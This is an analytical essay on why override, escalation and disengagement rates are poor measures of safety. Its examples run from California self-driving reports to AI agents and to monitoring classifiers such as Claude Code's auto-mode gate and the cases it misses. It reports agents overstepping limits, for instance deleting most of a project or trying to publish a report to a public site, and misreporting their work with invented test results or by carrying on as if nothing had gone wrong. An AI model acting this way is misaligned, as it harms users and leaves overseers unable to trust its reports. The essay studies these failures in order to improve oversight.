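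The count therefore mixed events that an agent's operator would record separately. It included overrides, where the driver grabs the wheel, and escalations, where the car detects a fault and hands back control. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* sorts the causes of disengagements into operator takeovers, the environment and other road users, and discrepancies in planning, control, perception, or hardware and software. Only some of these causes are failures of the driving system.

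#### Definitions, drivers and routes

Companies could also interpret the definition differently. Deciding whether "safety required" a takeover is a judgement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has since described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that reported every takeover would look worse than one that reported only those it considered necessary. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a specialist's blog post from 2022, assumes that the robotaxi company Cruise counted the same way as the year before, but says that its main rival, Waymo, may have used a different method.

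Driver caution affects the number of disengagements even if the definition of a disengagement is clear. Suppose two companies test identical cars, and each car approaches a cyclist. One test driver takes over early, and the other waits while the car passes safely. Only the first company has a disengagement to report. Nobody can observe what its car would have done without the takeover.

Companies also test on different routes. According to an article that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reposted, Cruise drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 test miles in one reporting year in San Francisco, where traffic is complex. A company testing on quiet suburban roads could have reported fewer disengagements per mile with a worse car.

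The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Favarò's *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* had already called the data from 2014 to 2017 fragmented and identified several shortcomings in the regulations.

#### Disengagements beside crashes

Cruise's 2017 figures show that disengagements and crashes can be only loosely connected. The article that Consumer Watchdog reposted attributes 21 of the 27 self-driving crashes reported in California during the testing period to Cruise. In both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, so at least one crash in each month must have happened without a reported disengagement.

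Some crashes happen before the test driver has any reason to take over, as when a car waiting at a red light is hit from behind. The State Assembly's briefing cites an analysis in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Cruise also attributed its crash numbers at least partly to driving in San Francisco, so those numbers don't show that its cars were worse than other companies'.

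Two years later, the rates of the two leading companies were almost the same. Automotive World's *Beyond disengagements and miles* gives 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and 0.082 for Cruise. These rates correspond to about 110 disengagements for Waymo and 68 for Cruise, so chance alone could explain the difference.

By 2022, Cruise's figure had improved from one disengagement every 30,000 miles to one every 40,000. The 4brad post argues that Cruise would hardly have opened a driverless service to the public if each disengagement meant a likely crash. That reading is reasonable, but it means that most of the disengagements counted involved little risk of harm.

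In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then started moving and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the State Assembly's briefing, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained its driverless permit. Waymo later carried more than a million passengers a month in California.

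The two companies' similar rates in 2019 did not predict this divergence. One crash four years later is weak evidence about their relative safety, and the DMV also had to consider the alleged misrepresentation. But the case illustrates the severity problem well. A disengagement count gives the same weight to a driver taking the wheel early as to a failure that would have put someone in hospital.

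A disengagement can also be dangerous if no one is ready to take control. In October 2021, a test car belonging to another company, Pony.ai, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that the driving system shut down after its software mistook a harmless rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location, and that the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown.

The reports also covered only testing. A company with a deployment permit, which allows it to serve the public commercially, didn't have to report disengagements for that service, so the public had no disengagement rate for the commercial service that carried most of the passengers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers. The disengagement reports for the year to November 2025 covered about 9 million test miles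 across all companies.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new regulations that ended disengagement reporting. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), manufacturers had argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially with a test driver in the car, and that other events are more closely connected to safety. The DMV accepted this argument and no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of a driving system's safety.

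The argument is sound, but the manufacturers who made it also had an interest in reporting less. The DMV explains the repeal by pointing to what the old definition included, and doesn't compare disengagement rates with crash rates. Its decision is good evidence that a regulator with more than a decade of these reports found them unhelpful, but it doesn't show how strongly disengagements and crashes are related.

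Companies must now report several kinds of event in place of disengagements:

| Event | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it |
| Hard braking | A test car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |

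They must also report crashes and miles driven in both testing and commercial service. Monthly reports of system failures during testing have replaced annual disengagement reports.

The system-failure report leaves out takeovers by a cautious driver when the car was driving well, but someone still has to decide why the driver took over. If a car with working sensors starts to turn in front of a tram and the driver takes over, the company might report degraded driving, or it might call the takeover a precaution and report nothing. The DMV can ask for more information about a reported failure, but it may never hear about a takeover that the company classified as a precaution.

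Hard braking requires no such judgement, because the car's own instruments can measure it. It can also plausibly cause harm. Federal regulators investigated Cruise in 2023 after complaints that its cars braked inappropriately hard and caused rear-end collisions, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. But hard braking can also prevent a crash, so the DMV narrowed the rule to avoid counting benign manoeuvres. A fall in hard braking would be an improvement only if collisions didn't rise.

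Companies' immobilisation reports have to include details that indicate severity: how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out and left Waymo cars stopped on the roads. Fifty cars that stop together during an emergency can do more harm than fifty that stop on different nights, even though the rate per mile is the same.

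The DMV had previously learned of immobilisations only from social media and news reports. San Francisco's transportation authority thought people probably reported only a fraction of the incidents, since most happened late at night when few people were around. The new reports should be more complete, though they will include some stops that are poor evidence of how well the software works. In 2023, for example, activists immobilised cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

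### Counting crashes directly

Driverless fleets have now driven enough that their crash rates can be measured directly. Waymo's driverless cars have had reportable crashes at a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. These figures apply only to the fleet and places studied, but they allow a comparison with human drivers. Disengagement rates don't, because human drivers don't have disengagements.

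National totals give some idea of severity. According to the State Assembly's briefing of June 2026, self-driving companies had reported 927 crashes to federal regulators in the previous 12 months. Since reporting began in 2021, they had reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. The totals don't measure risk per mile, and two deaths are too few to compare companies.

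Crash counts also miss some harm. A car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes may contribute to a death without touching anyone. Crashes are a much closer measure of injury than disengagements, but a fleet could have fewer crashes that are more severe. A regulator therefore needs to see injuries as well as the total number of crashes.

AI agents have no equivalent of these crash reports. A damaged car is visible and the other driver usually complains, whereas a wrong refund or a leaked file may leave no sign. An operator has to look for such harm, for example with random audits, before it can compute a rate.

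### Harm in flagged Claude Code sessions

The closest published comparison for coding agents comes from Anthropic, which examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded, on a second scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

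Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic found that the rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level it tested.

Unlike an override rate, this measure accounts for severity and separates damage the user asked for from damage the agent caused on its own initiative. If the result holds for Claude Code in general, sessions where people answered more prompts had more serious harm, not less.

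But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. To get the share of all sessions with serious flagged harm, we would have to multiply each percentage by the share of sessions that the pipeline flagged. If it flagged 1% of sessions in both modes, there would be 6.3 sessions with serious flagged harm per 10,000 under manual approval and 2.4 under auto mode. If it flagged 3% of auto-mode sessions and still 1% of manual ones, the auto-mode figure would be 7.2. Auto mode has the higher rate when the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

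Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, which could differ if, for instance, the pipeline flags sessions in which the classifier blocked something dangerous. Those sessions would add to the auto-mode total without adding harm, which would lower the percentage.

Users also chose their own mode. Some developers may have kept manual approval because they were working on live databases, where a mistake is more likely to reach level 7, and this riskier work could explain part of the gap. But auto mode lets Claude work for longer without a break, so an auto-mode session probably contains more actions that could go wrong, and the gap per action could be wider than the gap per session.

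In manual approval sessions, a person may not have seen the harmful command, because many users have rules that let some commands skip the prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions in these sessions followed a prompt that the user approved.

The grader may also introduce bias. If it is a model similar to the classifier, it may tend to miss the same harm that the classifier let through, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode was used would help to settle this.

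Anthropic also doesn't state how many sessions it graded. With 1,000 in each mode, the result would be 63 against 24, which is very unlikely to be chance, but with 100 in each it would be about 6 against 2, which could easily be chance. Here too, Anthropic has an interest in a result that favours auto mode, and outsiders can't check the figures.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm, though it agrees with the trial with planted commands, which wasn't affected by users choosing their mode. It is better evidence that a session in which a human could refuse actions can still end in serious damage, and that an operator can't assume such sessions are safer.

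### Damage with no override to count

The file-damage reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* include harm that an override rate would miss. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from software projects' issue pages, and excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

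The 80 reports in which users had turned on automatic approval are drawn from all 290 reports, not just those with confirmed losses. Still, when a user has turned off prompts and an agent deletes her files, she has no prompt to refuse, so the override rate per prompt leaves out the deletion. The rate per action includes it as an action that nobody overrode, just like a harmless one.

An agent can do harm without asking for permission even if the user hasn't chosen automatic approval. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor, for example, let their agents change files inside the project folder without asking by default. One Cursor user switched off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

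In the 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks, agents rarely escalated after the event. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but by then 40% of cases with a known outcome were beyond full recovery.

Counting rollbacks as overrides may also miss the worst losses. Users could easily undo the damage in 31% of the cases with a known outcome, often with a single command, and those cases are the most likely to produce a rollback in the log. A user who has lost the only copy of a document has nothing to roll back.

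People outside the session have even less chance to intervene. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. If it hadn't, the people whose information was in the report would not have received a prompt and might never have found out. Like the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, they could have been harmed with no way to override the system.

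### When fewer interventions go with better outcomes

Surrogates sometimes work. Fleming and DeMets regard blood pressure as an apparently reliable surrogate for judging low-dose diuretics, because trials had shown that lowering it with those drugs also reduced strokes and heart attacks. They warn against assuming the same of a new blood-pressure drug. Researchers had to measure strokes and heart attacks before they could rely on blood pressure, and their evidence covered only the kind of treatment they had tested.

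In some cases, people intervened less and results stayed the same or improved. Anthropic's staff intervened less in late 2025 while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although those figures don't measure harm. A more controlled example is YoloFS, a filesystem built by the same researchers who collected the file-damage reports. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect what changed and undo it. Because a snapshot can't undo a leak, YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

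On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents with the usual safeguards (99%) and needed fewer interactions with the user. In another 11 tasks, a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of these tasks. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they remained separate from the real files, so the user could still reject them.

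Reducing the number of interactions was safe in this test because damage to files remained reversible, not because the agents made fewer mistakes. On an ordinary filesystem, without the snapshots or the separate copy of changes, the damage could have lasted in all 11 destructive tasks. The researchers measured task results separately from the number of interactions and used the same tasks in both conditions. However, there were only 11 destructive tasks, and the routine ones gave agents little opportunity to do harm, so the result supports the design more than any particular intervention rate.

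An airline could try to create similar conditions for its own override rate. It would assign customers at random to the old or new version of its agent, keep the same supervisors and rules for prompts, and use planted cases to check that the supervisors' detection rate was stable. It would then audit both versions for harm, including harm from small refunds that no supervisor saw. If the override rate and audited harm rose and fell together over several updates, the airline could reasonably rely on the rate for a while after another update of the same kind. If it then let the agent do something new, such as change customers' contact details, it would have to measure harm again.

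## Feeding escalations and overrides back into evaluation

An operator can often learn more from a single override than from the override rate, if someone works out what went wrong and tests whether a change fixes it. Anthropic describes an evaluation as an input for an AI system plus logic for grading the output. For example, an airline can add a refund request that its agent refused to an evaluation once it can replay the request and knows what the agent should have done.

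### One refund, from log to test

The agent escalated the $620 refund, and the supervisor refused it because the ticket was non-refundable. The agent appears at first to have proposed a payment that the airline didn't owe.

To check this, the airline needs a full record of the event: the conversation, the booking data the agent retrieved, the versions of the model and policy, the reason for the escalation, the exact screen the supervisor saw, her decision and how long she took.

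The supervisor should also note any missing information immediately. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, tested this timing at Airbnb, where an AI system suggests replies that support staff can use or ignore. In about 2,000 cases, staff labelled the suggestions either during the conversation or after it. Checkers then compared the labels with the conversations. They agreed with the notes on missing information 76.5% of the time when staff wrote them during the conversation, and 63.9% when staff wrote them afterwards. Timing made almost no difference to the other labels, such as which of two replies was better.

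The airline then chooses which events to examine. Suppose supervisors refused 66 of the month's 500 escalations. An expert can label all 66, but they won't include bad refunds that a supervisor approved or cases that the agent should have escalated. So the airline adds a random sample of 100 of the 434 approvals and the 300 unreviewed actions from its random audit.

The $620 refund gets one label for the escalation and another for the override. The escalation was required because the sum was over the limit. To label the override, a second supervisor opens the full booking without knowing what the first one decided. She finds that the airline had cancelled the flight, which makes any fare refundable under its policy, so the agent's draft was right and the override was wrong. If the airline had counted every refusal by a supervisor as an agent error, it might have trained the agent to deny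 customers refunds they were owed.

The next step is to find the cause.

| Possible cause | How the airline can check | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give the agent complete data and a clear rule, and see whether it still errs | New instructions, training or another model |
| Policy text | Have several experts apply the written rule separately, and see whether they disagree | A clearer rule |
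| Tool | Compare what the tool returned or displayed with the underlying record | A repaired tool or screen |
| Reviewer | Show the same screen to other reviewers, and see whether they decide correctly | Training or fewer requests |

The airline shows the original screen to five other supervisors, and four refuse the refund. When they see the full booking, all five approve the refund. The screen listed the fare type but not who cancelled the flight, so the main cause is the tool. Retraining the first supervisor would have achieved little, since most of her colleagues make the same decision from the same screen.

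To make the case repeatable, the airline copies the booking into a test environment with a simulated customer. The agent passes if it drafts a $620 refund, says in its approval request who cancelled the flight, and waits for approval before paying. The business-software company Salesforce recommends checking the billing system rather than the transcript to confirm a refund, because an agent can announce a refund that never happened. The airline also adds a matching case in which the customer cancelled and no refund is due, so that an agent that requests a refund for everyone fails.

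The airline then makes only one change, adding a "cancelled by" line to the approval screen. If it also rewrote the refund policy and installed a new model that week, it couldn't tell which change had helped.

Finally, the airline reruns each test case several times, because an agent's answers vary. It also reruns its older cases and checks which results changed, since a rise from 180 to 186 passes out of 200 could mean that ten cases that used to fail now pass and four that used to pass now fail. Because the fault was in the screen, supervisors also have to judge the two bookings. If most now approve the first and refuse the second, the new line works. Both cases stay in the test set so that the airline will notice if a later redesign drops the line again.

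### Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions

Anthropic built a test set of this kind for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The set contains 52 real actions that an employee denied or someone later flagged. Anthropic says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it.

The classifier has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no on each action, and a slower stage reasons about the actions the filter flags. Anthropic compared the filter alone with the full classifier on three sets of actions.

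| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but raised missed overreaching actions from about 3 to 9. The full classifier also missed real overreach three times as often as synthetic leaks. If Anthropic had tested only on synthetic cases, the classifier would have looked much better.

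In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the filter and compare designs. The design that did best on them may have done so partly by luck, so the miss rate on new cases could be somewhat higher.

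#### Caught and uncaught cases

A larger problem is that the set contains only cases that somebody noticed. Anthropic's later trial with planted commands suggests how much this can matter. The classifier missed 6 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused (4%), but 110 of the 910 that they approved (12%). A test set built only from the refusals would have put the miss rate at 4%, when it was 11% for all 1,053 commands.

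All of those commands were clearly dangerous. The gap can be far wider if some are more subtle. For example, Claude might attempt 100 overreaching actions, 60 blatant and 40 subtle, and employees might notice 50 of the blatant ones and 2 of the subtle ones. Those 52 would become the test set. If the classifier misses 15% of blatant actions and 75% of subtle ones, it would miss about 9 of the 52, or 17%, but 39 of all 100, including 30 of the 48 that nobody noticed.

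The gap may be smaller in practice. An employee may have let an action through because she was tired, so it could closely resemble the ones her colleagues caught. Flags added later also help, since they don't depend on the person who answered the prompt. But the test set can't show whether the gap is large or small. To find out, Anthropic would need cases from a random audit of actions that nobody had questioned.

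A set of caught cases is still useful for detecting when a system gets worse. If a new version of the classifier missed 20 of the 52 actions instead of 9, Anthropic would have good reason not to release it.

### A customer-service agent improved from its traces

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a full feedback loop for a customer-service agent on a financial platform. The agent searches a collection of help articles, and a ranking model orders the results. A language model then decides whether to answer from one of them, ask a clarifying question or hand the customer to a person. The system logs every stage in a trace, so a reviewer can see where a wrong answer began.

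When the agent hands over a conversation, the staff member sees its attempted reply and up to 50 articles from the search, and marks the one that solves the problem, if there is one. If the right article ranked too low, the case becomes a training example for the ranking model, with seven wrong articles for contrast. If the evidence was available but the language model made a bad choice, the case can help train that model. If no article fits, someone has to improve the search or write a new article. Each update has to pass a replay of saved conversations before it reaches the live agent.

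The traces showed that the language model was not the main problem. On 309 past questions, the right article was among the top 50 search results 97% of the time, but the ranking model put it first only 56% of the time. The language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then picked the right article in 81% of cases. Replacing it with GPT-4o changed the result by less than one percentage point. A team that blamed the language model for every wrong answer might have paid for a bigger one with almost no improvement.

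Wu and colleagues instead retrained the ranking model and, separately, the model that makes the final decision, using past conversations that the team had reviewed. They tested each change alone and both together on 200 conversations kept out of training. A conversation counted as correct only if every turn was correct.

| | Original decision model | Retrained decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking model | 86.5% | 90.5% |
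| Retrained ranking model | 88.5% | 92.5% |

Wu and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they could attribute two points of the gain to the ranking model and four to the decision model. These gains are small, since two points is four conversations, and the researchers don't claim the differences are statistically significant. But the 200 conversations are a fairer test than cases developers also used for tuning.

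After launch, reviewers judged that the new agent handled 89.52% of 1,508 live sessions correctly, compared with 79.00% of 1,508 sessions for the older system. Customers reached the two systems through different entry points, so those using the new agent may have had easier questions.

Better answers probably reduce the number of customers who need a person, but the study can't show whether the agent hands over the right ones. Its test data did not have comprehensive labels for whether each action, including a handoff, was correct. Corrections made at handoff also come only from conversations that reach staff, so they don't cover customers who accept a wrong answer and leave.

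### Corrections from support staff at Airbnb

At Airbnb, staff corrected the system as part of their ordinary work. Forty support workers labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 each per day. For each case, they compared two suggested replies, said whether they would use one and why, rated the supporting documents and named any missing information. A worker who ignores a suggestion is in effect overriding it, so the override rate falls as the share of suggestions that staff adopt rises.

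This process shortened the time to update the models from three months to weeks. The share of relevant documents among the system's top 75 search results rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, and adoption of the suggestions rose by 4.5%. However, training on labels that people had made outside live conversations had already raised the share of relevant documents to 67.0%, so about half of that gain came from having suitable training data at all. The test cases also came from the staff's own labels, which favours a model trained on more of them.

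*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes a similar loop for an internal assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees at the chip company Nvidia. The assistant used a large model to route each question to the right source. In one repair, the team replaced it with a specially trained model about a tenth of the size, which routed questions with 96% accuracy and responded faster. The team received limited feedback from users, a problem for any operator that relies on people to volunteer corrections.

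### Overrides as training data

An override can be a training example as well as a test case. If a supervisor changes a refund from $620 to $540, the airline has a preference pair, which consists of a rejected response and a better one for the same request. Training on such pairs makes the model more likely to produce the better response and less likely to produce the rejected one.

The pairs have to include more than one kind of correction. Wu and colleagues trained their decision model on 117 pairs. In 53 of them, the agent had given an unsuitable answer when it should have asked a question, and in 26 it had asked a question when it could have answered. The other 38 replaced one answer with a better one. If all the pairs had been of the first kind, the agent might simply have learned to ask more questions.

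A simple refusal is harder to learn from, because it doesn't include a better response. It may also be unclear what the person refused. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from agents. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be objecting to that one step or to any plan that needs the password, and an agent trained on the refusal could learn either lesson.

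Approvals have a more serious flaw, because users may approve requests out of haste instead of preference. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described generating the code without reading it. The researchers conclude that a system shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

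These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't show what share of approvals is careless. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. But the planted-command trial, in which testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, illustrates how careless approvals would affect a training set. A model trained to predict the testers' answers would learn that a dangerous command has an 86% chance of approval. If it allowed any action with at least an 80% chance, it would let such commands through. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model would already be predicting the testers' answers correctly.

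Airbnb's results suggest two ways to get better labels. One is to check which of the replies staff prefer they also adopt. Training on the preferred replies raised a helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the preferred replies that staff also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy 0.137, both better than before training. The other way is to filter out unreliable labels. A language model removed 14.3% of the examples for training the search models and 34.5% of those for training the reply-writing model. The system then found 70.8% of relevant documents instead of 67.0%.

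An airline could similarly train on refusals that a second supervisor has confirmed and approvals that an audit has found harmless. It should exclude approvals given in two seconds at the end of a long shift. Clean labels make a large difference. Fine-tuning taught Qwen3.5-9B to apply a cost threshold almost perfectly, but every answer in its worked examples was correct.

### When the rate becomes a target

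When a manager rewards a low escalation rate, people can lower it without improving the agent. If 10% of the airline's cases require escalation and the target is 5%, the agent can meet the target only by failing to escalate at least half of those cases.

Customer service teams usually aim for a high containment rate, the share of conversations that end without being passed to a human. This rate counts customers who gave up as well as those whose problems the agent solved. If the airline hides the option to speak to a person, and 50 of every 1,000 customers give up instead of reaching one, containment rises by five percentage points even though the agent solves no more problems than before.

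A high override target creates the opposite problem. In the hypothetical log of 400 prompts, supervisors refused 12 actions, and in one version of the example 10 of those refusals were right. A manager who suspects them of clicking through prompts might demand a refusal rate of 6%, or 24 refusals. If the supervisors don't get better at spotting bad refunds, they would have to refuse 12 more good ones to meet the target. Then 14 of their 24 refusals would be wrong, and customers would wait longer for money they are owed.

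Salesforce's help site shows why a lower escalation rate isn't always better. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, staff at first celebrated when the site's agent handed only 1% of conversations to people. The company later raised the share to 5% because customers got better outcomes. Salesforce has also given 26% as the rate at launch, so the 5% can look like a rise or a fall depending on the starting point.

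A low handoff rate also doesn't mean that the agent resolved everything else. Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025) reports that the agent resolved 84% of questions and handed over 4%. If both figures have the same denominator, about 12% of questions were neither resolved nor handed over. A containment rate wrongly counts these as successes.

#### A steady 32%

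Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) covers businesses that used its agents between February 2025 and April 2026. It reports that the rate of escalation from AI agents to people held steady at 32%, and describes the remaining conversations as solved without human help. A companion page, *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition*, presents the steady rate as proof that agents can take on more work without making service worse.

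The steady rate shows that staff didn't receive a growing share of the agents' conversations, which matters to a business planning how many people it needs. But the quality of service could still have changed, as two hypothetical quarters with 1,000 conversations each show.

| | Early quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that need a human | 260 | 400 |
| Required escalations made | 250 | 280 |
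| Needless escalations | 70 | 40 |
| Escalation rate | 32% | 32% |
| Missed escalations | 10 | 120 |
| Recall | 96% | 70% |

The escalation rate is the same in both quarters, but twelve times as many customers fail to reach the person they need. The conversations that Salesforce counted probably changed, since the average agent went from two skills to six during 2025. A steady rate on harder work could also mean the agents improved. To tell which happened, Salesforce would have to check a random sample of the conversations that never reached a person and find out how many of those customers came back with the same problem.

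The growth figures add to the uncertainty. The main report says agents handled 170 times more customer-service chats, while the companion page says their share of service sessions grew more than 170-fold. If the companion page is right, agents handled less than 0.6% of sessions at the start, because their final share can't exceed 100%. Businesses may have chosen those first sessions because they were easy.

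The sample includes only businesses that had active agents in production every month. It excludes any company that switched its agent off after bad results, so the 32% applies only to customers who kept using the product. Salesforce sells that product and has an interest in presenting the rate as good news.

Counting completed work doesn't fill the gap. Salesforce also reports "agentic work units", each a task that an agent completed. Critics object that this measure can fail to reflect real business outcomes, according to the trade publication CX Dive (2026). A wrong refund would presumably also count as a completed task.

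### What official texts require

Official texts provide for overrides and system monitoring, but they don't set a target rate. One example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under its item Manage 4.1, organisations should carry out plans for monitoring AI systems after deployment, including ways to collect and evaluate user feedback and to handle appeals, overrides and incidents.

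The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 14 requires that these systems be designed so that the people overseeing them can stop them and can disregard, override or reverse their output. Those people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output too much. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Under a July 2026 amendment, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

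An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. For a system that does, a working stop button and a log of overrides would be only part of the evidence for effective human oversight, because even a reviewer who approves everything has the power to override. How often she catches planted cases would be much better evidence that she can avoid relying too much on the system.

### Figures to publish with a rate

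California replaced its disengagement counts with reports of more specific events, and an operator of AI agents can likewise publish more than one number. If the airline announced that its agent escalated 5% of actions last month and that supervisors refused 13.2% of the escalations, readers would need the information in the table to interpret those rates. The table's figures are illustrative and cover the same month.

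| Figure | The airline's month | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 500 escalations in 10,000 actions; 66 refusals in 500 prompts | The same 66 refusals are only 0.66% of all actions |
| Case mix | 6,000 enquiries, 2,500 booking changes and 1,500 refunds | Harder work can raise both rates even if the agent is the same |
| Escalation precision and recall | Precision 90%; recall about 88% (66% to 98%) | An agent can escalate the right number of cases but the wrong ones |
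| Detection rate | 30 of 40 planted cases (75%); about 1.4% of acceptable actions wrongly refused | Few refusals can mean a good agent or an inattentive reviewer |
| Audit result | 3 harmful actions in 300, or about 95 (20 to 275) among the 9,500 that nobody reviewed | Neither rate includes harm that no one saw |
| Severity | About $48,000 at risk in the harmful actions that supervisors stopped; about $15,000 lost in unreviewed ones | One large loss can outweigh many small errors |

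The recall figure assumes that 450 of the 500 escalations were required and that the audit of 300 actions found two the agent should have escalated. That rate implies about 63 missed escalations among the 9,500 unreviewed actions. The range is wide because the audit found only two missed escalations.

The airline should also give the dates and the versions of the agent, policy and approval screen, since a change to any of them can move the rates. A small operator may not be able to afford all of this every month. The denominator and case mix are already in the log, so reporting them costs almost nothing. After those, a random audit is probably the best use of a limited budget, because it can reveal both missed escalations and unseen harm.
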